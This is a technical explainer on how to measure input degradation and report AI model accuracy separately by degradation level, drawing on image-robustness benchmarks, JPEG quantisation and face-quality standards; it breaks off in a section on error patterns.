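# Reporting AI model performance by level of input degradation

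## What is a degraded input, and how is the degree of degradation measured?

A degraded input is an image, recording or text that lost information or was distorted before it reached an AI model. Common causes are noise, blur, compression, poor light and fog. Examples include an underexposed X-ray, a phone call over a bad line, a photocopy of a photocopy, and the picture from a car's camera in heavy rain. The damage is unintentional, unlike in an attack, where someone alters an input to make the model get it wrong. Developers mostly test models on clean inputs, so the figure they publish is usually clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without degradation.

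A level is one step on a scale of degradation, such as none, mild, moderate or severe. Results by level, which statisticians call stratified results, are accuracy and error rates reported separately for each step. Much of the difficulty is in defining the scale, because two teams can both write "moderate blur" and mean quite different amounts of blur.

### Why one average misleads

A hypothetical inspection system examines photographs of machine parts for defects. It gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 and reports a defect when the score is above a threshold, say 0.5. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as a defect in a sound part, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is there, such as a crack. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but also flags more sound parts, and raising it does the opposite.

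Suppose that half the parts in the test set are defective, at every level of degradation, so that guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Level | Accuracy | Share of test photographs | Share of factory photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Mild | 95% | 15% | 30% |
| Moderate | 85% | 4% | 25% |
| Severe | 60% | 1% | 15% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies at each level, weighted by the share of photographs at that level. For the test set, this gives 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 95 + 0.04 × 85 + 0.01 × 60 = 96.65, or 96.7% after rounding. The last column shows the field mix, meaning the share of inputs at each level in actual use, for the factory, which has dusty lenses and bad lamps. With that mix, overall accuracy is 88.15, or 88.2%. Out of 10,000 photographs, the same system gets 335 wrong with the test set's mix and 1,185 wrong with the factory's, and about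 half of those 1,185 errors come from the severe photographs.

The test average also barely changes when the system fails on severely degraded photographs. If accuracy on them dropped from 60% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, the test average would fall by 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy in the factory would fall by 1.5 points.

A buyer who knows the four accuracies can weight them by the share of photographs at each level on their own site to estimate overall accuracy there. The four accuracies can't be recovered from the single figure of 96.7%. The estimate assumes that half the factory's parts are defective, as in the test photographs, which is unrealistically high. When defects are rarer, the balance between false positives and false negatives matters a great deal. Among 100 severely degraded photographs, 50 show a defect, and the system misclassifies 40 of the 100. If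 all 40 errors are misses, four in five cracked parts pass inspection, whereas if all 40 are false positives, the system catches every crack but four in five sound parts are scrapped.

All this requires someone to assign each photograph to the right level of degradation. There are five common ways to do this, and they differ most in whether they still work once the model is in use, when inputs have no clean original.

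### The setting of the process that did the damage

Testers who degrade clean inputs themselves know exactly how much degradation they added, because they chose the setting. For image noise, the setting is usually a variance. The tester adds a random amount to every pixel, and the variance measures how widely those amounts spread around zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. A variance of 0.01 on the 0-to-255 scale would be invisible, so a variance is little use without its scale.

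Variance also ignores how strong the signal was to begin with. A hiss that hardly matters under a shout can bury a whisper. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two, usually in decibels:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. A tester who mixes clean speech with noise knows both powers. In real use, software has only the mixture and must estimate the ratio, for instance by measuring the noise in the pauses between words. This works tolerably for a steady hum but much less well for a room full of other people talking.

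For compression, the usual setting is the JPEG quality factor, which runs from 1 to 100. JPEG is a file format for photographs that saves space by discarding detail that people hardly see. It works as follows:

1. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at half the resolution in each direction.
2. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. A frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites the 64 pixel values of each block as 64 other numbers. One stands for the block's overall brightness, and the rest stand for patterns that run from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. This step on its own loses practically nothing.
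4. The encoder divides each of the 64 numbers by a step size of its own and rounds the result to a whole number. Here the information goes.
5. It packs the whole numbers tightly, without further loss. A viewer later multiplies them by the step sizes again, but nothing can undo the rounding.

The quality factor is used only to choose the step sizes. Cogranne (2018), in *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables*, gives the standard rule, which starts from a fixed table of 64 entries. For a quality factor F of 50 or more, S = 200 − 2F; below 50, S = 5000 ÷ F. Each step size is (50 + S × table entry) ÷ 100, which the usual software rounds down and keeps between 1 and 255. The table entry is 16 for overall brightness and 99 for the finest pattern, so their step sizes are 1 and 4 at quality 98, and 8 and 50 at quality 75.

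A block might have a value of 415 for overall brightness and 20 for the finest pattern. At quality 98, both values are preserved exactly. At quality 75, the brightness is stored as 52 steps of 8, which decodes to 416. The fine pattern becomes 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the pattern is lost. If it was part of a hairline crack, that part of the crack is lost too. Lane (1999), in *JPEG image compression FAQ, part 1/2*, warned that errors too small for the eye to see might cause trouble for anyone who analyses images by machine.

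Quality 75 therefore does not mean that 75% of anything survives, and its meaning varies between programs because the format lets each one choose its own table of step sizes. When Lane wrote, a setting of 50 in Apple's software corresponded to about 80 in the free software of the Independent JPEG Group, and the scale in Paint Shop Pro ran backwards. Programs still differ. Photoshop, Lightroom and many digital cameras use their own tables, according to Cogranne. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* (2022) notes that, among free encoders, libjpeg follows the standard rule but mozjpeg does not. *DocQT* (2026), a study of forged documents, found more than 800 different brightness tables in the working image archive of a single organisation, MAIF. A tester who writes "JPEG quality 30" should at least name the program, and preferably publish the table.

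Compression has a practical advantage over the other settings because the file stores the step sizes, which a viewer needs to decode it. *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed images, matched the table in each file's header against the standard tables and recovered the right quality factor for all 3,716 test files, in about a hundredth of a millisecond each. All of those files used standard tables, so the result does not extend to cameras and programs that use other tables. The header also describes only the last save. If someone saves a photograph at quality 20 and then again at 95, the header indicates quality 95, but the image still has the damage from the first save.

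The alternative is to estimate the setting from the pixels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial and academic software that does this for photographs of faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) compressed police mugshots at known settings and checked whether ten programs could rank them by compression level. They scored the programs by rank correlation, where −1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Nine programs scored between −0.82 and −0.97, and the tenth scored −0.18.

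Blur was harder to measure. The standard artificial version is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Sigma, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging extends. Yang and colleagues blurred mugshots at eight sigma settings, from 0 to 7 pixels. The best of 20 programs reached −0.86, and five scored around zero or in the wrong direction.

Some of that shortfall may come from the scale and not from the software. The eyes in these photographs were anywhere from about 15 to about 600 pixels apart. A blur of 7 pixels hardly touches a face of the larger size and obliterates one of the smaller, yet both count as the worst setting. A program that judged how blurred the face really looked would lose marks for it. A later NIST presentation uses a better scale. Yang (2025), in *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, divides sigma by the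 distance between the eyes:

B = sigma ÷ inter-eye distance

For the largest faces, a blur of 7 pixels gives a B of about 0.012. For the smallest, a blur of a single pixel gives about 0.067, more than five times as high. In Yang's preliminary results, the similarity scores between two photographs of the same person fell as B rose. The distance between the eyes is a natural unit for faces because researchers already use it to measure resolution. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the number of pixels between the pupils as the common measure. The same idea applies to other subjects, and for the inspection system the sensible unit would be the width of the smallest crack that matters.

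In use, software can measure only one of the two quantities needed to calculate B. It can measure the distance between the eyes in the photograph, although heavy blur makes the eyes harder to locate, but it has to estimate sigma.

### Ranked severity levels

A ranked scale replaces the setting with a few ordered steps. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of damaged photographs, has five severity levels for each kind of damage. This lets blur, noise and fog share one axis on a chart, but the levels are only ranks. Level 4 is not twice as bad as level 2, and level 3 blur need not reduce a model's accuracy as much as level 3 noise.

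Someone also has to choose how severe each level of degradation is. The makers of KADID-10k, an image collection for research on picture quality, chose settings so that the five levels would look evenly spaced to people, then collected ratings from crowd workers to check. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) re-examines those ratings for 10,125 images. Mean quality fell in nearly even steps, from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and finally 2.01 at level 5. For 3 of the 25 kinds of distortion, though, the ratings did not fall steadily from level to level. Levels that look evenly spaced to people may also affect a model very unevenly.

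Inputs in real use don't come with a severity level, so a person or a program has to assign one. *DistortBench* tests whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can do this. Goyal and colleagues distorted each of 100 clean photographs in 27 ways at five severity levels, producing 13,500 images. They showed 18 models each distorted image without the original and asked them to pick the correct distortion type and severity from four options like "Gaussian blur, level 3".

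The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three people with imaging experience answered the same questions for 256 of the images. Individually they averaged 60.2%, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, give or take about six points. The best model therefore did about as well as a person, though both often chose wrongly.

The low scores come more from errors in severity than from errors in type. One wrong option always names the right type with the wrong severity, so a test-taker who recognised every type but guessed every severity would score 50%. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model tested, scored 51.6%. Individual human annotators got the type right in 83.6% of cases and the severity right in 69.9%. When models got the severity wrong, they more often chose a level that was too mild, which is the worse direction for anyone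 relying on a model's own assessment of whether a picture is good enough.

Accuracy also varied with the level. The best model scored 64.7% at level 1, 54.4% at level 3 and 73.0% at level 5. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose throughout, from 38.4% to 72.9%. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered accuracy in four out of five comparisons.

These scores may overstate true ability. Of the three wrong options, one shares the right answer's type and another shares its level. In most questions, the right answer is the only option that shares its type with one option and its level with another, so a shrewd test-taker could find it without looking at the picture. Scores around 60% suggest that neither the models nor the people exploited this much, but if some did, their true ability is lower still. The results also date from April 2026 and include only one proprietary model, so they are a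 weak guide to newer models, which may do better.

### Similarity to a clean original

A tester who still has the clean original can compare the two versions directly. The oldest such measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and take their mean, the mean squared error. Then, for brightness values from 0 to 255:

PSNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

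A higher PSNR is better. If every pixel is 10 steps too bright, the mean squared error is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. But very different kinds of damage can give the same PSNR. If 99% of the pixels are perfect and the other 1% are off by 100 steps because compression has smeared away a crack, both figures are the same as before. The inspection system would work well on the first photograph and fail on the second.

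The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an attempt to improve on this. It slides a small window over both images and compares average brightness, contrast, and the pattern left after adjusting for both. Identical images score 1. A uniform shift in brightness lowers the score only slightly, because contrast and pattern stay the same, while smearing a crack lowers it a lot in the windows that contain the crack. But the reported score is usually an average over all windows, so a large photograph can still score well when a small crack in it has been smeared.

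Both measures require the original input, so they can't be computed once a model is in use. In the laboratory, they can at least put different kinds of damage on one numerical scale.

### Physical quantities

Some degradation occurs in the environment before a camera or microphone records anything, so it makes sense to measure the environment itself. The standard example is measuring fog by visibility in metres, which is roughly the distance at which an observer can still make out a dark object against the horizon. One study of model confidence, discussed later, sorts its results by visibility. Darkness can similarly be measured by illumination in lux.

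A physical quantity, such as visibility in metres, means the same thing whatever the camera, software or file format, and people outside the field already understand it. A road authority can act on "unreliable below 50 metres" but not on "unreliable at fog level 4". However, the quantity describes the scene, not the image. When visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away is still fairly clear, while one 45 metres away in the same photograph has almost disappeared.

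Whether the degree of degradation can be measured when a model is in use depends on the equipment. An airport or motorway with a visibility sensor can measure visibility continuously. Someone with only a photograph generally lacks such measurements, so NIST's tests of face-photo software include only quantities that software can measure from the image. These include the angle of the head but not the exposure time, even though a long exposure is a common cause of motion blur.

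### Scores that predict usefulness

The remaining approach is to estimate how well a model is likely to do on an input, without determining what happened to that input. This estimate is called a quality score, and it is computed from the input alone. For photographs of faces, the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, defines a unified quality score and a set of component measures. Some components concern the capture, such as sharpness, exposure and compression artefacts. Others concern the person, such as whether the eyes are open, the mouth is closed and the head is straight. The reference implementation is a free program, Open Face Image Quality (OFIQ).

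The unified score and its components are both available during use. The score helps in deciding whether to take another picture, and the components help explain to the person in front of the camera what to change.

Because the score is a prediction, it can be checked against actual recognition results. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* distinguishes two types of error. A good photograph can get a low score, which means taking another, or a bad one can get a high score, which leads to a recognition failure later. To measure the second type, NIST takes pairs of photographs of the same person and sets the threshold so that recognition software fails to match 1% of the pairs (false negatives). It then discards the 1% of photographs with the lowest quality scores and counts the failures again. If the scores predicted failures perfectly, none would remain.

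Yang illustrates the procedure with eight photographs. Three of them, with quality scores of 74, 32 and 27, fail to match. Discarding the lowest-scoring photograph lowers the failure rate from three in eight to two in seven. Discarding the lowest three lowers it to one in five, but this also removes a photograph that matched despite scoring 29, and it leaves in the failure that scored 74.

A quality score does not exactly measure degradation. A sharp photograph of someone with their eyes shut scores badly on one of the standard's components, although it has lost no information. The score is also specific to its task, so a high score for a face is not evidence that software could read the name badge on the same person's jacket.

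## How much accuracy is lost at each level, by models and by people?

Once every input has a level, the simplest way to report results is to give the accuracy at each level. Researchers have often combined these accuracies into a single score, a practice strongly influenced by the ImageNet-C dataset. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing programs that name the object in a picture. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels each, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

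### Scores that compare a model with a reference

Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For one kind of damage:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at levels 1 to 5 ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5

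The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second score, the relative corruption error, counts only the errors that the damage adds:

relative corruption error = sum of (model's error rate − its clean error rate) over the five levels ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

This made-up example shows error rates, in per cent, for a reference model and two newer models on inputs with one kind of damage.

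| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 |
| Model B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 33 | 75 | 95 | 250 |

Models A and B both have a corruption error of 250 ÷ 350, or 71%, so they make fewer errors on damaged inputs than the reference does. Subtracting five times the clean error from each sum leaves 150 for each new model and 150 for the reference, which gives a relative corruption error of 100%. The new models therefore lose as many points to the damage as the reference does, and they make fewer errors only because they started with fewer.

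Neither score shows the difference between models A and B. B's accuracy barely changes up to level 3 and then drops sharply, while A's drops sharply with even the mildest damage and declines slowly after that. B is the better choice for a user whose pictures are mostly at levels 1 and 2, and A is better for a user with many at level 5. Both scores also give every level the same weight, which will rarely match the mix of levels in actual use.

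ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had a clean error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it made 55% as many errors on clean photographs. Its lead was much smaller on corrupted photographs, where its mCE was 76.7%, with scores for individual corruptions ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had barely changed between the two generations of networks.

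### Losses at mild, moderate and severe levels

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) later ran a similar but larger test on vision-language models, using 49 distortions. It applied 42 of them at three levels each and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at a single level, for a total of 133 settings. The March preprint covers 11 models with downloadable weights, and its main comparisons use the nine that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first.

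The nine models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMBench mostly tests whether a model can recognize what is in a picture, and the models scored between 85% and 91% on it with clean images. MMMU-Pro has university-style questions with up to ten options, and the models scored between 31% and 42% on it. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each set, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so a drop of a point or two for a single model may be due to chance.

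The table gives the MMBench results by level. Each row covers 378 cases, nine models times 42 distortions.

| Level | Average drop | Drop of 1 point or less | 1 to 3 points | 3 to 10 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 points | 80% | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| Moderate | 1.9 points | 48% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| Severe | 4.5 points | 25% | 30% | 35% | 10% |

Each average drop is the losses minus the gains. At the severe level, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% went from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro the average drops were smaller, at about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points.

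The drop at the severe level averages 4.5 points, but few individual distortions produce a drop close to that. Severe JPEG compression, at quality 20, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the three Qwen models and 0.6 for the three InternVL models. Severe elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, reduced the accuracy of each of the nine models by between 23 and 29 points.

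Enlarging the picture sixfold reduced accuracy the most, by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to interpolation, in which software fills in the pixels between the original ones. But enlargement need not delete anything, so the drop may have more to do with how the models handle very large images than with lost information. Turning a picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, although it loses no information. A buyer interested in degraded inputs should consider these two cases separately.

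The results for compression also depend heavily on who compressed the images. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark with 40 kinds of damage and questions on 34 abilities. On a reduced question set, 11 models averaged 65.0% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% on damaged ones. Compression lowered the average to 56.2%, a loss of 8.8 points, compared with 9.9 points for blur and 3.1 for weather effects.

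So compression barely reduces accuracy in VLM-RobustBench but is one of the worst kinds of damage in MLLM-IC. The two test different models, with mostly older ones in MLLM-IC, and their scales also differ. VLM-RobustBench stops at quality 20, whereas Qiu and colleagues set the top level of open-ended scales at the point where a person can only just recognise the picture.

MiniGPT-4 also appears unaffected by image damage in MLLM-IC, where it scored 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on damaged ones. But it had very little accuracy to lose, and it would rank first in a table that showed only the drops.

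### Why the look of the damage is a poor guide

In VLM-RobustBench, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points. Glass blur moves pixels short random distances, as frosted glass does, and at the mild level the picture still looks fairly good. Severe darkening, which cuts brightness to a tenth, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, although it makes the picture look worse than mild glass blur does.

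The average drop of 1.6 points across nine models is uncertain, because Saxena and colleagues also report an average drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models alone, which would leave the other six with almost no loss. They also report that severe darkening changed the answers to an average of 4.2% of questions from right to wrong, so the average drop can't be larger than 4.2 points. Even a drop that large would be about half the drop from mild glass blur.

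One reason may be that a darkened picture has lost less information than it seems. Cutting brightness to a tenth reduces the 256 brightness values of an ordinary image file to about 26. The result looks nearly black to a person, but the pixels are still in the right places, and software could multiply their values by ten to get a coarse version of the original. Glass blur instead moves pixels to the wrong places without changing the picture's overall brightness.

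Saxena and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, which they do not test. Most of these models cut a picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Darkening and noise leave the layout within a patch intact, but glass blur and warping rearrange it, so the patch may no longer resemble anything in the training data.

Glass blur, oddly, did less harm as the level rose. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mild level, 5.6 at the moderate and 4.1 at the severe. The levels differ in sigma, the amount of smoothing, so heavier smoothing may partly cover up the scrambled pixels. If so, the scale is at fault, and "severe" glass blur is not really a worse case of the same damage.

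Saxena and colleagues checked, for each model and distortion, whether the drop in accuracy ever shrank from one level to the next. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect the models' true behaviour, because repeating the test would give the same answers. But the results also depend on chance in the choice of questions. If a distortion had no effect and its three levels produced slightly different drops in random order, five of the six possible orders would count as a reversal. Since most mild drops are under a point, many of the reversals are probably noise.

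Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) provide better evidence in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, a study of text reading. In a pilot, they adjusted 18 kinds of damage until each changed the pictures by the same amount. They measured the change with LPIPS, a score that compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and is meant to follow human judgement. VLM-RobustBench has no such check, and its levels rest on its developers' sense of what looks worse. If visible damage predicted difficulty, all 18 kinds should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

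Some types of degradation reduced accuracy much more than others. Averaged over six models and four levels, frost reduced accuracy by 2% of its value on clean images, fog by 4%, darkening by 6%, motion blur by 29%, glass blur by 45% and pixelation by 46%. The pilot had only 100 questions, too few to distinguish the effects of frost and fog, but the gap between 2% and 45% is too large to be due to chance. All the questions depended on reading text, which makes blur especially harmful, so the order may differ for questions that don't require reading.

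A single ranking by appearance therefore puts different kinds of damage in the wrong order, and for some kinds it also misorders the levels. Results by level need a separate row for each kind of damage.

### Loss as a share of what the picture contributes

A vision-language model can sometimes answer a question correctly without using the image. For example, the bananas in a picture are probably yellow. No amount of blur makes such guesses less accurate, so they make a model look more robust than it is.

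To find out how much the picture helps, Saxena and colleagues gave the models the questions without the images. They define:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy with no image

share of visual gain lost = drop in accuracy ÷ visual gain × 100%

They call the second quantity relative corruption error, although it is not the score of that name from ImageNet-C.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. In its worst degradation setting, accuracy fell by 30.2 points to 60.0%. That drop is a third of its clean accuracy but 63% of its visual gain (30.2 ÷ 48.2).

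On MMMU-Pro, the same model had a visual gain of only 11.4 points, and its worst drop was 9.0 points. That is less than a third of its worst drop on MMBench, but it equals 79% of the visual gain. Averaged over the nine models, the visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The small drops on MMMU-Pro are weak evidence of robustness because the pictures added little accuracy to begin with.

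Dividing by a small visual gain also magnifies noise. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, two settings removed more than 100% of the visual gain, which would mean that a damaged picture is worse than none. Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the 7.4-point drop exceeded the 7.1-point visual gain by only about two questions out of 532.

The same model scored higher with damage than without it in 74% of all settings, probably because every setting is compared with one clean score. If that score was, by chance, two or three questions too low, dozens of settings would look like improvements. These gains are too small to show that lower quality really helps. Real improvements are possible, though, and *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) argues for adapting images to the model instead of always making them cleaner.

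A model can be much more accurate with an image than without one and still not rely on fine detail. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. These models represent a picture as a list of small pieces called tokens. Removing 75% of the tokens at random lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. With no image, the models they tested fell to near chance, so they were using the picture, but a rough impression of it was enough to answer most of the questions they could answer with the full image.

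Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object they were asking about, in pictures that had contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered "yes" for 96% of the original pictures and still answered "yes" for 90% of the altered ones. An object's outline and surroundings can reveal what it is. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases.

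A model that recognises a gearbox from its outline will score well on blurred photographs of gearboxes, but that score doesn't measure whether it can find a hairline crack, which is what a parts inspector needs to know. Accuracy that stays flat across degradation levels is reassuring only if the questions depend on the detail that the degradation destroys. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that most items in such tests do little to distinguish between models.

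### Documents, charts and tables

Reading tasks come closer to meeting that condition, because a single misread digit can spoil an answer. After the pilot, Cheng and colleagues built OCR-Robust, a test of 812 questions that require reading text in an image and reasoning about it. One part has 482 questions on documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and similar material, and the other has 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They tested 18 systems at three levels of damage, using glass blur, motion blur, warping, snow, and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue parts of the picture a few pixels apart.

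Their main measure of risk is worst-case retention:

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy in any of the 15 conditions ÷ clean accuracy

Each in its worst condition, the 18 systems kept on average 82.6% of their clean accuracy on documents and similar material, and 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. Colour shift caused much of the loss on charts, and at its severe level several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy. That seems natural, since the answer often depends on matching a thin coloured line to a legend.

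These figures look worse than they would under everyday damage, for two reasons. Cheng and colleagues chose the five kinds of damage partly because they lowered accuracy and showed differences between the models. Worst-case retention is also the lowest of 15 results, which would fall below the average by chance even if the damage had no effect. Both reasons apply equally to charts and documents, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two.

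The models' ranking also changes. These are the results for three of them on charts, tables and diagrams, with the lowest accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.624 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.717 | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.860 | 61.5% |

Of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is the most accurate on clean inputs and the least accurate at the most severe level of degradation. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose it and might then be disappointed by its results on bad scans.

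Retention can also mislead, because it can fall even when a model gets more answers right in every condition. Cheng and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to reason step by step before answering. Its clean accuracy on the chart set rose from 49.4% to 76.1%, and its accuracy in the worst condition rose from 31.2% to 45.2%, or 14 more right answers per 100 questions. Its worst-case retention nevertheless fell from 0.632 to 0.594, which on its own would suggest that reasoning made the model more fragile.

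Reasoning does not always help this much. On MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% with clean images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. After each version's worst drop, the scores were nearly equal, at 26.9% and 26.2%, though the reasoning version stayed well ahead on average over all 133 settings. Drops and ratios help find weak spots, but a choice between models should be based on the accuracy that remains.

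Real documents often have several kinds of damage at once, but there is little evidence on how combined damage affects accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of moderate distortions on GPT-5.1 with the document set. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, 1.9 times the sum of their separate losses. For other pairs, the ratio was as low as 0.7. Results from one model at one level can't establish a general rule, but they show that adding the separate losses is not a reliable way to estimate the combined loss.

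The pair test also gives some idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. GPT-5.1 scored 61.6% on the undamaged pictures in the document set in this test and 60.6% in the main results, a difference of five questions on the same set of 482.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in OCR-Robust's main comparison are GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. The later conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* has 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and repeats the main findings that mild glass blur lowers accuracy by about 8 points and the worst settings lower it by up to 34. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a side test on documents, where it kept 91.7% of its clean accuracy on average across the damaged conditions, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.2. That test compares only two models from one company, and the newest models may do much better.

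### People on the same images

A model can fail on a degraded image because it doesn't use the information that remains or because the image no longer contains the answer. The model's accuracy at each level doesn't distinguish these causes, which need different fixes. If the inspection system scores 60% on severely degraded photographs and people score 95% on the same ones, the cracks are still visible and the factory needs a better model. If people also score 60%, the factory probably needs better lighting to make the cracks visible.

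In 2017, Dodge and Karam found that human vision was more robust to noise and blur than neural networks, even networks with extra training on the same noise or blur (cited in Hendrycks and Dietterich). Networks have changed so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current models.

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, has a more recent human baseline. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover counting, positions, common sense and trick details. The researchers damaged both the image and the wording of the question, for instance with blur in the image and typing errors in the text. People got about 80% right. None of the five models averaged more than about 65% for any kind of image damage, and the strongest was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old.

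The study describes the human result as a drop of roughly 20%. That would be true only if people scored 100% on the clean versions, and people rarely do on questions that include deliberate tricks. A human baseline also needs a score on the clean versions, so that errors from carelessness or badly written questions aren't counted as accuracy lost to degradation.

Guessing pushes the other way. Suppose that people always answered correctly when they could work out the answer and otherwise picked one of the four options at random. If a is the share of questions they could work out:

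a + (1 − a) ÷ 4 = 0.80, so a = 0.73

On that assumption, 73% of the questions were still answerable, and people guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. The same calculation for a model that scores 65% gives 53%. For at least 20 of every 100 questions, then, people could work out the answer from what was left and the model could not, so those would count as the model's failures. The 27 or so that people could not work out are doubtful, and it would be unfair to count them all against the model.

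Researchers can improve on this rough sum by recording human answers for each question. Several people answer each damaged question, and it counts as answerable at that level if most of them get it right. The results for each level should include the model's accuracy on the answerable questions, which measures the model itself. They should also include the share of questions that remain answerable, because this measures the damage and would improve with better cameras or cleaner scans.

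Some benchmarks use human judgement earlier, when they set the levels. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of chart reading, set its severity levels with the help of 42 people. Qiu and colleagues capped their open-ended scales at the limit of what people can recognise. Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation because it made letters unreadable even at a moderate level. This excludes images too degraded for people to make out, but recognising a picture is easier than answering a question about it. For example, a person can still tell that a blurred image is a bar chart when the numbers on its axis are illegible.

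If people can answer a question about a degraded input, the information is still there, but their failure is weaker evidence that it's gone. A model might still answer correctly, since software can brighten a photograph that looks black on a screen. Human accuracy also depends on who is tested and how they view the input. A radiologist can see more in an underexposed X-ray than a student can, and anyone sees more with time to zoom in.

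## Which mistakes become more common as the input gets worse?

Two levels with the same accuracy can have quite different errors. Suppose the parts inspection system scores 85% on both blurred and noisy photographs. Blur can erase a hairline crack, so most errors on blurred photographs may be missed cracks. Noise adds dark specks that the system may mistake for cracks, so most errors on noisy photographs may be false positives. In that case, an inspector should recheck the parts that pass when the photographs are blurred and the parts that fail when they are noisy.

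### Answers pile up on a few categories

The classic evidence on image classification comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). The researchers altered photographs in 12 ways, including noise, blur and reduced contrast, most at several strengths. People and three neural networks of the time sorted the photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle, which were equally common in the test. The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and gave 82,880 answers in all.

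To measure how concentrated the answers were, Geirhos and colleagues used the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all answers that name category i. A system that uses all 16 categories equally often scores 4 bits, the maximum, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. If half the answers are "bottle" and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 2.95 bits.

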